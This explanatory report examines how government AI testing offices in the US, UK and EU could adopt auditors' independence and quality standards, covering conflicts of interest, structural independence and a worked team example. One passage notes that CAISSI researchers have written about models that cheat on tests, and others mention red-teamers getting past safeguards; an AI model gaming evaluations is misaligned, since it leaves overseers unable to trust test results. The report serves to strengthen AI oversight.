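# Independence and quality standards for government bodies that evaluate AI systems

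## Government AI testing offices and the standards auditors already follow

An AI evaluation office is a government unit that tests artificial intelligence models, made by companies or by the government itself, and reports its findings. Its staff look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or designing toxins, and for weak safeguards and security flaws. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union each set one up in 2023 or 2024. Ministers, companies and the public rely on the results but can seldom repeat the tests, so they need the testers to be competent and free to report what they find.

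Like AI testing offices, government auditors examine bodies more powerful than themselves, and outsiders have to take much of what they find on trust. Over the decades, auditors have written standards on who may examine whom, what examiners must know, what evidence they must keep and who checks their work. They did not write these standards for AI, and how much of them an AI office can use is an open question.

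### What an AI evaluation office does

Testers first need access to a model. Some developers (the companies or agencies whose systems are under test) publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, so anyone can download it. The American office assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, after its weights were published in June 2026. Testing a closed model requires the developer's consent or a law that removes the need for it. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 notice from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, reports that developers frequently provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. This helps testers because a model's refusal to write malware, for example, gives them little idea of whether it could.

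Staff then choose what to measure. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruiting notice from December 2025, shows the range fairly well: automated and human-assisted tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, tests of biomolecular design, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to see how it fails. There are also uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with the model's help than without it. Open-ended answers need a judge to score them. The judge is sometimes another language model, whose scoring someone has to check. The office reports the results to the developer, which may be able to fix a flaw before release, to other parts of government, and sometimes to the public.

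### The American, British and European offices

The American office is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST within the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick remade it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It took its present name after President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes the order's muddled reception. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and chemical weapons. By May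 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

None of this rests on a statute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis from a news site that covers AI, notes that nobody in the federal government or at the leading companies is legally required to listen to the centre, whose newly chosen head the White House removed in April 2026 after four days in the job. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In June 2026, a committee unanimously approved a bill to write the centre into law. By mid-September, none of the AI bills that committees had cleared over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

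CAISSI is not the only American evaluator. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, through a classified process, which models have cyber abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Developers can then give the government up to 30 days with such a model before they release it to other trusted partners. This part of the order involves NIST only as a channel for consulting the Commerce Secretary. The order rules out mandatory licensing, but people disagree about how voluntary the scheme is. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls it a de facto licensing system. The White House finished the framework in August but did not release it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The administration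 had already made the developer Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), so other developers may not feel entirely free to decline to take part.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. No act of Parliament created it, and it cannot compel a developer to hand over a model. Transformer put UK AISI's funding at almost six times that of its US counterpart, CAISI, and its staff at more than three times. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic issued with their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. So an office without legal powers can still do work that developers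 act on, at least while those developers choose to cooperate.

Unlike the other two offices, which only test AI systems, the EU AI Office also enforces the law. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and its powers come from the AI Act of 2024. Article 92 of the Act lets the Office evaluate a general-purpose model when a company's documents don't show whether it complies, or when the Office wants to investigate a risk on a European scale. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing. These powers took effect in August 2026.

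### Audit, inspection, laboratory test and AI evaluation

People use these four words loosely, and the standards that go with them differ.

| Kind of examination | What the examiner asks | Yardstick | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Do the facts match what ought to be the case? | A law, a contract, an accounting rule or a programme's stated goal | An auditor checks whether an agency spent a grant as the law required |
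| Inspection | Is this site, unit or activity in order? | Rules or good practice, usually over a narrower field than an audit | An inspector visits a prison and looks at its medical unit |
| Laboratory test | How much of some property does this sample have? | A validated method that gives other laboratories the same answer | A laboratory measures the lead in a toy's paint |
| AI evaluation | What can this model do, and how easily can someone get past its safeguards? | Often none that people agree on | A testing office gives a model a series of hacking tasks |

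The term "evaluation" can be confusing in the United States, where inspectors general also use it for the systematic studies they publish of their own agency's programmes. Those studies are related to audits and have little to do with testing a model on hacking tasks.

An AI evaluation is mostly measurement, much like a laboratory test, but a government testing office usually also judges what it measures. When it concludes that a safeguard is inadequate, or that a model is too dangerous to release, it is doing an auditor's work: judging the conduct or product of a developer whose money and reputation are at stake.

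### The auditors, and the three parties to an audit

Three American institutions matter most. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is Congress's audit body and is outside the executive agencies it examines. An inspector general (IG) audits and investigates an agency from within, and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. The founding law for IGs is the Inspector General Act of 1978. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), which Congress created in 2008, sets the IGs' shared rules and runs the reviews in which one IG's office checks another's work.

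GAO's auditing standard names the parties to an examination. The engaging party requests the work, the responsible party answers for what is being examined, and the auditor examines it. When a congressional committee asks GAO to examine a housing programme, the committee is the engaging party, the housing department is the responsible party and GAO is the auditor. This arrangement works largely because the department did not order the audit and cannot cancel it.

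Pre-release testing of a closed model blurs the line between the responsible party and the party that engages the auditor. The developer is the responsible party because it built the model. Under a voluntary agreement, it also decides whether the examination takes place, which makes it close to a joint engaging party. NIST's own recruiting notice describes companies as partnering with CAISI "for support in evaluating their most capable models", much as it would describe clients. Auditing standards recognise seven ways that outside pressure can distort an evaluator's judgment, and this is one of them.

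Other kinds of AI testing arrange the parties differently. When a foreign open-weight model is tested, the government requests the evaluation and the developer has no say. But the government may have a stake in the result. CAISI's mission includes both assessing adversaries' systems and working for American dominance of international standards, so a finding that a Chinese model lags behind is welcome. Testing for a government purchaser is closer to the classic pattern. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support evaluation at the point of purchase. In that arrangement, the buyer requests the evaluation, the vendor is responsible for the system, and CAISI examines it. The European Commission both requests the evaluation and conducts it, and may then impose a fine.

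### Three standards an AI office could borrow

The Yellow Book is the common name for generally accepted government auditing standards, or GAGAS. GAO writes them with the help of an advisory council drawn from government, private firms and universities, according to GPO's *GAO Releases New Government Auditing Standards for 2024* (2024). They cover financial audits, reviews of financial statements, attestation engagements (in which the auditor reports on a claim or subject that another party is responsible for) and performance audits, which assess whether a programme works. AI evaluations are most like performance audits. The current text, GAO's *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024), mainly differs from the previous one by requiring each audit office to look for risks to the quality of its own work and address them before they do damage. Offices had to have a system for doing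 this in place by 15 December 2025, and have until 15 December 2026 to finish evaluating it.

GAO says auditors follow the Yellow Book "as required by law or regulation or as they elect". The Inspector General Act requires federal inspectors general to follow it in all their audits. The Single Audit Act requires the same of auditors of states, cities, universities and charities that spend more than a set amount of federal money in a year. Some states also require their own auditors to follow it, and other auditors adopt it by choice.

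CIGIE's Blue Book, *Quality Standards for Inspection and Evaluation*, is for the quicker and more varied studies that IGs do outside formal audits. It covers many of the same subjects, including independence, competence, evidence and follow-up, but in less detail, and it gives examiners more freedom to choose their methods. The Inspector General Act requires CIGIE's members to follow the council's professional standards, so the Blue Book is binding when federal IGs carry out an inspection or evaluation, but it binds only them.

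ISO/IEC 17025 is a standard for testing and calibration laboratories, published by two international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC. The current edition dates from 2017. It requires a laboratory to be impartial and to keep clients' information confidential, but it focuses mainly on measurement. A laboratory must validate any method it invents, work out how uncertain its results are, and state the rule it uses to decide whether a measurement is a pass or a fail. Assessors from an accreditation body check whether the laboratory meets these requirements. The standard is voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it. For example, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission accepts safety tests on children's products only from laboratories with this accreditation.

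### Whether any of them binds an AI office

No government AI testing office is required to follow the standards auditors already follow. CAISSI is not an inspector general and does not conduct audits for one, so the Inspector General Act does not apply to it, and no regulator has told it to seek accreditation as a laboratory. Executive Order 14409 makes the government's access to models subject to confidentiality and the protection of intellectual property, but it contains no provisions on the testers' independence from developers or from their own superiors, or on outside review of their methods. American law does not apply to UK AISI, and no British statute puts a comparable duty on it. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because any outside experts the Commission hires to evaluate a model must be independent of every AI provider. That rule does not apply to the EU's AI Office itself.

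Some weaker rules apply. The Information Quality Act of 2000 requires federal agencies to adopt guidelines for the accuracy and objectivity of what they publish. NIST has such guidelines, but they do little for unpublished results. The Commerce Department's inspector general may also audit CAISI and must follow the Yellow Book when doing so. A Senate bill would go further and require audits and reports by GAO and an inspector general, according to the unofficial summary in congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Such audits examine whether the centre spends its money properly and does its job, but they would not by themselves give it a standard for testing models.

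An office could adopt a standard voluntarily. For CAISI, the easiest would be the laboratory standard, ISO/IEC 17025, because NIST's calibration services already use a quality system based on it, and NIST runs a programme that accredits outside laboratories to it.

### Why auditing is still a useful model, and where it fits badly

Even if AI evaluation is mostly measurement, the laboratory standard, ISO/IEC 17025, is probably not enough. It is strongest on whether a result is correct, and covers much less of what to do when a minister dislikes the result or a legislature cuts the budget of the people who produced it. The Yellow Book and the laws around inspectors general exist because those things happen. Most of their rules concern the examiner and hardly depend on the subject, so the question of whether a tester may hold shares in the company under test is the same for a language model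 as for a bridge contract.

Audit standards fit AI testing least well in their reliance on criteria, the established measures that auditors compare facts with. If a law requires four-fifths of a grant to go to rural clinics, an auditor who adds up the payments and sees that only three-fifths went there has a finding. But if a model completes 30 of 50 hacking tasks, no law sets how many is too many, and experts might not agree that those 50 tasks were the right ones.

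Executive Order 14409 leaves "covered frontier model" undefined, and the NSA's director both sets the classified threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same office sets the standard and verifies whether models meet it, with nobody outside equipped to catch an error. The objection is strong. Secrecy may well be justified for the test questions, which lose their value once developers can train on them, but it is a poor reason to have no outside review, since some outsiders have security clearances. The article proposes using federally funded research centres that already do classified work for the Defense Department.

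The methods for testing AI are less settled than an auditor would like. CAISSI's draft guidance on measuring uplift is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. UK AISI published technical guidance on gaps in frontier-model testing only in October 2026 (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). CAISSI's researchers have also had to write about models that cheat on tests, a problem auditors don't face when they examine a ledger.

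The contrast with auditing can be overstated, though. Performance auditors often examine programmes whose goals are vague or missing, and the Yellow Book still requires them to find suitable criteria. They may draw on expert opinion, technical norms or the record of similar programmes. An AI office could do the same, and could also use the capability levels that several developers have published as the points at which they promise stronger safeguards. Testing a model against its developer's promise is a recognisable form of audit, with the drawback that the developer wrote the criteria and can change them.

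AI evaluators also have little time. Most audits look back at money already spent or a programme already running, and can take many months. The framework under Executive Order 14409 gives evaluators at most 30 days with a system before its release, when the developer may still be changing it. They have to choose their criteria quickly and often alone, and criteria they chose themselves are easier to relax under pressure than criteria written into law.

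## The seven threats to an evaluator's independence

The Yellow Book requires auditors to be independent of the responsible party, which for an AI evaluation office is usually the developer. GAO's *Independence*, the Yellow Book's section on this, requires auditors to be impartial and to look impartial to an outsider who knows the facts. It also lists seven kinds of threat to independence and gives a procedure for deciding whether the work can go ahead.

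### Independence of mind and independence in appearance

Paragraph 3.21 of the 2024 text defines independence of mind as the state of mind in which auditors can work free of influences that compromise their professional judgment. Independence in appearance is the absence of circumstances that would lead a "reasonable and informed third party" to conclude that something had compromised the auditors' integrity, objectivity or scepticism.

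The auditor has to imagine the third party as someone with the skill and experience to assess the work, who weighs every relevant fact that the auditor knows or ought to know, including any steps already taken to deal with the problem. A newspaper reader who hears that a tester once worked for an AI company may be suspicious. The informed third party also knows that she left nine years ago and worked on payroll software. But the third party also knows that the company offered her a job last week, even if newspapers haven't reported it.

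An office can have either kind of independence without the other. Suppose a tester has never worked for a developer, owns no shares and has no friends in the industry, but after some weeks with one model he has grown fond of it and reads its ambiguous answers generously. An outsider could find nothing wrong with his circumstances, so an office full of people like him would look independent even though it wasn't.

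Matt Clifford's case is closer to the reverse. Clifford chaired ARIA, a British public research funder, and in 2026 also took a job with Anthropic. The chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote that his plan to keep both posts created "a clear conflict of interest". The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reported that nobody alleged he had acted improperly, and that both employers said the ethical wall separating his two roles had held. He still resigned from ARIA on 7 September so that the new job would not become "a distraction", according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). ARIA does not test models, but a testing office could easily end up in the same position, with fair-minded staff and results that few people trust.

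Because nobody can inspect a tester's mind, the Yellow Book's procedure mostly examines circumstances that anyone with the right papers can check, such as who employs her and what she owns. Paragraph 3.30 sorts these circumstances into seven types of threat.

### What the seven threats are

A self-interest threat is the risk that money or some other interest will improperly sway an evaluator. A tester who owns shares in the developer or is negotiating for a job there has such an interest. In June 2023, Ian Hogarth, an investor with stakes in several AI companies, became chair of the British taskforce that later turned into UK AISI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* records what he agreed to do about those stakes. He disposed of his holdings in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and also in Faculty, which the department had not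 considered in scope. He did so at the price on the day he became chair, so he could not profit from anything that happened afterwards. He kept shares in Stability AI but arranged to receive no personal gain from them.

An office can also have its own interests. One of GAO's examples is an audit body that finds a serious error in its earlier work and may be reluctant to admit it. An AI office would be in that position if it discovered that a scoring bug had made last year's model look safe.

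A self-review threat arises when evaluators have to judge something that they or their office helped to make. They may be reluctant to find fault with it even if they have no money at stake. AI testing offices are prone to this threat because governments also want them to help developers. President Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI to collaborate with leading American developers to protect the private sector from AI security risks, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*. If CAISI's scientists helped a company design a filter against hacking requests, CAISI would face a self-review threat when it later tested that filter.

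Management participation occurs when an evaluator takes over decisions that belong to the developer. A tester might vote on the company committee that decides when to release a model, or write the company's plan for fixing the faults she found. Under the Yellow Book, having someone else do the checking can often resolve a self-review threat, but no safeguard is enough once auditors have taken on management's responsibilities. Evaluators can still give ordinary advice. A tester can explain to the company's engineers how she got past one of the model's safeguards and answer their questions, but she shouldn't choose the repair for them.

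A bias threat comes from political, ideological or social convictions. A tester who believes that nobody should publish a model's weights faces this threat when she assesses an open-weight model. GAO's examples include loyalty to a group or a level of government, so a tester who badly wants American companies to win faces it when she assesses a Chinese competitor. A preconception counts only if it is strong enough to affect the tester's objectivity, or to make the informed third party think it has.

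Familiarity threats arise from personal ties between an evaluator's staff and a developer's. A tester's husband may run the developer's safety team, a senior tester may have dealt with the same company for so long that its staff have become friends, or a former member of the testing team may have joined the developer, knowing how her old colleagues test. Collin Burns, the newly chosen head of CAISI who was removed in April 2026, had been a researcher at both Anthropic and OpenAI (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Whatever the reason for his removal, an office led by someone with that career would have to ask how recently he had worked with the people behind each model it tested. The same question will come up about many good candidates, because the companies employ so many of the people who know how to test these systems.

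These last threats are easy to confuse with self-interest. A tester who is lenient with a company because he admires its politics is biased. If he is lenient because old friends built the model, the threat is familiarity, and if he also hopes those friends will hire him, it is self-interest as well. The remedy depends on which threat is present, since selling shares removes a financial interest but does not end a friendship.

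Undue influence is pressure from outside the evaluating office. A developer might offer early access to a model only if the office drops its tests of biological design. The pressure can also come from the office's own government. GAO's examples include unreasonable deadlines, funding cuts that stop auditors doing their job, interference in appointments and pay, and the power to overrule what a report says. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites two former officials who said in November 2026 that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had also stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. Critics feared that its findings could be altered or muted in deference to the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps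 more money, but those possible benefits don't bear on its independence.

A structural threat comes from the evaluator's place in government, even if nobody tries to influence its findings. For example, a defence ministry's testing unit faces a structural threat if it reports to the general who commissioned the targeting system it is testing. If the general asks the unit to soften its wording, it also faces an undue influence threat.

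Private developers complicate this, because the Yellow Book's definition assumes that the body under audit is also part of government. In 2026 the Commerce Department formally made the decision to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, though Transformer attributes the outcome to a contest among people close to the president and describes CAISI's role as peripheral. Any report CAISI then wrote on those models would have come from inside a department with a decision to defend. This is closer to a structural threat than to management participation, because the department was acting for the government and not running Anthropic. The report later covers the tests that auditors apply to an office's place in government.

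### The decision procedure

The procedure has five steps, which GAO's *Generally Accepted Government Auditing Standards Conceptual Framework for Independence* sets out as a flowchart.

1. Identify the threats to the office as a whole, to the team and to each member. The office does this when it takes on a new evaluation, moves staff onto a team or agrees to do other work for the developer, and again whenever it learns something new.
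2. Judge how serious each threat is, then judge them all together, because several small threats can add up to a large one. A threat is unacceptable if it could affect the evaluator's judgment, or if it could lead the informed third party to conclude that it had. Either is enough.
3. Apply safeguards. The Yellow Book's examples are consulting an independent third party, having another organisation do or redo part of the work, having someone outside the team review it, and taking the person with the conflict off the team.
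4. Check whether the safeguards have removed the threat or reduced it to an acceptable level. If so, write down the threat and the safeguards, and go ahead.
5. If they haven't, decline the work, or stop it if it has begun.

A separate branch of the flowchart covers other services that auditors have provided to the body under audit, such as designing a computer system. Auditors first check whether the service destroys independence outright under the Yellow Book. If it doesn't, and the body's managers asked for the service, auditors can proceed only after confirming that those managers have someone who knows enough to oversee it.

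Disclosure is not a safeguard, because telling readers that a tester owns shares in the company doesn't change the tester's judgment, and readers have to guess how far to discount the result. The Yellow Book does require disclosure when the law makes government auditors provide a service that conflicts with an audit they must also do, and they can neither refuse the service nor reduce the threat. They must then describe the threat and modify the statement in their report that they followed the standards.

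The remaining safeguards require staff that small offices may not have. In March 2024, the two internal auditors of Deschutes County, Oregon (2024), told their audit committee that they had never had an uninvolved colleague review an audit, because both of them worked on every one. A specialist AI team inside a much larger institution can have the same problem if the only people who understand a test are those who ran it.

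Stopping also has more serious consequences for an AI office than for most auditors. An auditor who declines to examine a housing programme can often hand the job to another firm, and the programme will still be there next year. A model may go on sale in 30 days whether or not the government has tested it. Officials will be tempted to decide that a doubtful test is better than none. Sometimes they will be right, but even then they should not present the result as an independent finding.

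Some threats come to light only after the report is out. Suppose an office learns a month after publication that one of its testers owned shares in the developer. Under paragraph 3.34, it has to determine whether the report would have been different had it known. If so, it must tell the developer, whoever requested the evaluation and all other known users, the same way it sent them the report, so that they stop relying on the affected findings. It must also take the report off its website and post a notice of the removal. It then decides whether to do more work, after which it can reissue the report with new findings, or repost the original if the findings haven't changed.

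This is fairly easy to follow for published reports. But much AI testing ends in a private briefing, and an office that kept no list of who heard the results couldn't withdraw them.

### A team with three conflicts

Suppose a five-person team has three weeks to test a company's model before its release. Its main task is to find out whether people can get past a filter that blocks requests for help with dangerous pathogens. One member left the company eight months ago and is still due to receive shares in it in two years. Another helped design the filter last year, when the office lent him to the company. A third wrote in a newspaper this spring that the company was reckless. The other two have no connection with the company.

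The shareholder has a self-interest threat, since a bad report could lower the value of her shares. Unlike Hogarth, she can't dispose of them, because she doesn't own them yet, but she could give up her claim to them. That would not fully resolve the problem, because auditors must be independent during the period covered by what they audit as well as during the audit, and the company may well have been training this model while she worked there.

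An outside review of her work probably wouldn't be enough to let her stay. A reviewer can read the attacks she tried on the filter and check how she scored them, but can't see the attacks she thought of and left out. She should leave the team. Leaving before the work starts is probably sufficient, but if she has already chosen the attacks, somebody else needs to choose them again.

The designer's case is harder to resolve because he worked on the filter as the office's employee, and the Yellow Book treats all the units of an audit organisation as one body when assessing independence. If he left the team, his colleagues would still be judging their own office's work, so another organisation, such as a national laboratory or another country's testing office, should test the filter.

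How much he decided also matters. If he suggested designs and the company's engineers made the choices, a thorough outside retest might reduce the threat enough for the office to report on the filter. If he decided what the filter would block, he was doing management's job, and the office should leave all evaluation of the filter to others. It could still test the model's other abilities, because for performance audits the Yellow Book allows such services when they are unrelated to the audit's specific subject. If he had designed the filter as a company employee before joining the office, the office would have no work of its own to defend. It would then probably be enough to remove him from the filter test and have an uninvolved colleague review the results.

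The critic is the hardest case to decide. She may have good grounds for her opinion, and an office that excluded everyone with a view on the leading companies would struggle to hire anyone who follows the field. A harsh critic may also be the person most likely to find a way past the filter. But she has publicly judged the quality that the office is now examining, and the informed third party would wonder how she would judge a borderline answer.

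The office can separate the parts of her work that call for judgment from those that don't. She can devise and run attacks, but two other people should score the answers by rules fixed in advance. She should not draft the conclusions, and someone outside the team should review them. If her article had been about this filter, or she had campaigned to stop the release, she should leave the team. The office might as well disclose the article, since the company will bring it up anyway, but disclosure would not be enough if she were scoring the answers.

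The office then has to look at the three conflicts together. A shareholder who gains from a good result and a critic who would welcome a bad one don't cancel each other out, because each can distort a different part of the test. The shareholder might skip a promising attack while the critic marks an ambiguous answer as a failure, and the report would contain both errors. Once the office has acted on all three conflicts, it has two unaffected testers, a critic in a limited role and three weeks. It should borrow staff or test less, and if neither leaves it with a team that can do the work properly, it should stop.

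### Whether an office can judge its own independence

The office judges itself at every step of this procedure. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that has studied how to hold AI developers accountable, warned that organisations that evaluate themselves may be more forgiving than outsiders. It was writing about developers, but an office short of time and specialists has much the same reason to be lenient. Asking how a reasonable and informed third party would see the matter does not prevent this, because the office itself answers that question.

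Defenders of the procedure can reply that it leaves a record. If an office writes "the shares are too few to matter" in its file, a reviewer can ask how many there are. GAO also describes checks on individual auditors, the audit team and the agency itself. Under the Yellow Book, auditors from outside an office periodically examine its system and a sample of its work.

The reply holds where there is a record, but the Yellow Book requires one only for threats that auditors have decided need a safeguard. In its flowchart, a threat they consider insignificant leads straight to "proceed", with no step for recording why. So the mistake a reviewer would most want to catch, dismissing a serious threat, may go unrecorded. The Yellow Book already requires more of auditors who help a client prepare its accounts. They must document how they judged the significance of the resulting threat, as well as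 any safeguards. An AI office could close the gap by doing the same for every threat it identifies, including those it dismisses.

Peer review can also come too late. Deschutes County's auditors have an outside peer review every three years, and by then a company may have replaced the model several times. For an important test, it would be better to consult a real outsider, with a security clearance if necessary, before the work begins. The Yellow Book already counts such consultation as a safeguard.

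Outsiders can also catch a bad judgment without seeing the office's files, if the basic facts are public. ARIA was satisfied with its ethical wall, but a parliamentary committee that knew about Clifford's new job objected. Anyone can read the terms Hogarth accepted and decide whether they were strict enough. The best argument for disclosure is that it lets other people check whether the office dealt with a threat properly, even though it doesn't remove the threat.

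Even complete records would help less against pressure from above, because an office can't remove a minister or the White House from its chain of command the way it can remove a shareholder from a team. For the procedure to work in that case, a mid-ranking official would have to record that her superiors' influence was unacceptable and then halt a test they wanted. She is unlikely to do that if they can dismiss her immediately.

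## Where the office sits in government and who directs it

An office can take a tester with a conflict of interest off a team, but it can't remove the minister above it. Auditors deal with this problem mainly through law. To prevent structural threats to independence, the Yellow Book has one set of tests for audit offices that report externally and an easier test for those that report only to their own managers.

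### The tests for external auditors

An external audit office reports to people outside the body it examines, such as a legislature. GAO describes three ways such an office can be structurally independent.

The simplest way to protect an audit office's independence is to separate it from the body it audits. The office can belong to a different level of government, as when federal auditors examine a state's housing programme, or to a different branch, as when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, examines an executive department.

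An office without that distance can rely on how its head gets and keeps the job. The constitution or a statute must provide for one of these arrangements:

- The voters of the jurisdiction elect the head directly, as some American states do with their auditors.
- The legislature elects or appoints the head, can remove the head, and receives the office's results.
- Someone else appoints the head, but the legislature confirms the choice, oversees or approves any removal, and receives the results.
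- A governing body set up by statute appoints the head, receives the results, and alone can remove the head. Most of its members must be independently elected or appointed and come from outside the organisation under audit.

An office with none of these can still qualify through a list of seven legal protections, but it needs all of them:

- The body under audit cannot abolish the office.
- If the office's head loses the job, the agency's head must tell the legislature and give the reasons.
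- The body under audit cannot interfere with which examinations the office starts, or with their scope, timing or completion.
- Nor can it interfere with what the reports conclude, or how and when they come out.
- The office must report regularly to a legislature or another independent governing body.
- The office alone chooses, promotes and dismisses its staff.
- It has access to the records and people it needs.

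A minister's choice not to interfere doesn't meet any of these requirements, because the next minister may choose differently. CAISSI has no founding statute, so it lacks the seven protections even if its superiors never interfere. The Senate confirms the director of NIST, who is also the centre's acting head, but Congress has no say in removing him. CAISSI's only remaining safeguard is its distance from the body whose system it tests, which would help if it tested a chatbot belonging to the state of Ohio but not one belonging to another federal department.

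### The weaker test for internal auditors

Many government bodies also employ auditors who work for their own management. The Yellow Book treats such an audit office as structurally independent if its head meets five conditions. The head must answer to the organisation's top or second official, or to the people who oversee its management, and must report results both to one of those officials and to the overseers. The head must also have access to the overseers, be outside the management of the unit under audit, and be far enough removed from pressure to report without fear of reprisal.

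This test does not require the legislature to be involved or the auditor to be confirmed, and it does not stop the top official from dismissing the auditor. An office that passes it counts as independent only for reporting inside the organisation. A department's head can reasonably trust an internal auditor who says that the payroll system is failing, but the public has less reason to, because the head decides what happens to both the finding and the auditor.

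When internal auditors examine outside parties, such as contractors, they can count as external auditors of those parties if nothing else impairs their independence. For example, a transport department's own auditors can check a road builder's invoices as external auditors, even though they could not give the public an independent opinion of the department.

### Independent of the company, dependent on the department

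CAISI's usual work is much like auditing an outside contractor. When it tests an OpenAI model, OpenAI has no authority over the centre's budget or director. Under the Yellow Book, the centre's place in the Commerce Department would not by itself prevent it from being independent of OpenAI. Auditors also do not have to be independent of whoever requested the work.

A department that promotes an industry may be less eager to hear bad news about it than a transport department is to find out whether a road builder has overcharged it. The Commerce Department's mission is to create the conditions for economic growth, which, as Transformer points out, could conflict with the centre's priority of ensuring safety.

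The centre also has promotional duties. A March 2026 briefing by NIST (2026) listed supporting "the diffusion and adoption of AI throughout the U.S. economy" first among its focus areas. NIST's current mission statement for the centre makes it the industry's main point of contact in government and charges it with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. If the centre's testers found a serious flaw in an American model, they would give foreign regulators an argument for regulation that the same office has to resist.

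A department that uses the models has a more mixed interest. The Defense Department awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025, and similar contracts to Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. The NSA, which decides which models count as covered frontier models, is part of that department. A customer wants to learn about faults before it relies on a product, but once its staff depend on the product, a bad report can also cost it money. A department that promotes the industry also has a reason to care about faults, since a disaster would hurt the industry, but that risk is distant and uncertain compared with immediate sales.

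Moving the centre would change these interests without removing them. Some lawmakers have considered putting it in the Department of Energy, the State Department or the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War), according to two people who spoke to Transformer. The Energy Department has national security resources but also a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The Defense Department would be testing products it buys. Lawmakers also want to study making the centre a separate agency within Commerce, which would remove it from NIST's management but leave it under the commerce secretary.

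### When the government owns the system

Suppose the Commerce Department builds an assistant for its export-licensing staff on a company's model. If CAISSI tests only the underlying model, the company is the responsible party, and the extension for contractors may apply. If CAISSI tests the whole assistant, including the databases it can read and the decisions it can make, Commerce is the responsible party. The secretary would then both answer for the assistant and oversee the people testing it.

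In that case CAISSI could not pass any of the external tests. At best it could act as an internal auditor, telling the secretary what is wrong, which might be very useful. But the department should not then present the results to Congress or the public as an independent evaluation. If the assistant belonged to NIST, CAISSI would for now fail even the internal test, because its acting head would manage the unit being tested.

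CAISI's agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA) falls between these cases. According to NIST, it covers purchases for USAi, GSA's platform for giving federal agencies access to AI tools. GSA doesn't supervise CAISI, so the reporting line poses little difficulty when the centre tests a vendor's model for GSA. If the centre tested USAi itself, it would be evaluating a system run by GSA, which also answers to the president. Sharing a superior may not matter much for an ordinary purchase, but it matters more if the White House has made the system a priority or directs the testers itself.

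An inspector general or the GAO could take responsibility for testing the government's own systems and borrow specialists for the technical work. The specialists would need protection from their usual managers, and the auditors would need to know enough to challenge the specialists' work. Another country's testing office would be even more independent of the government being tested, and CAISI and UK AISI have run joint evaluations. But few governments would let a foreign office examine a classified system.

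### CAISSI's names, directors and superiors

Lutnick announced the first name change in June 2025. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed it as a continuation of the institute's core mission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, saw a larger change, a shift in emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation. The centre stayed in NIST and kept testing models, but its new description as industry's point of contact supports Stanciuc's reading.

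Transformer reports that people attributed Collin Burns's removal in April 2026 partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, his former employer. Chris Fall, who had been an adviser to the deputy secretary of commerce, replaced him.

At about the same time, Lutnick reportedly asked two people at the White House to co-manage the centre: its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. The claim comes from an unnamed senior Commerce official quoted by the news site The Information, as summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). It is unclear what co-managing involved in practice.

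Fall's tenure was also short, and a department spokesperson confirmed on 20 July that he had resigned after about three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official described the appointment as interim from the start. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by 8 November.

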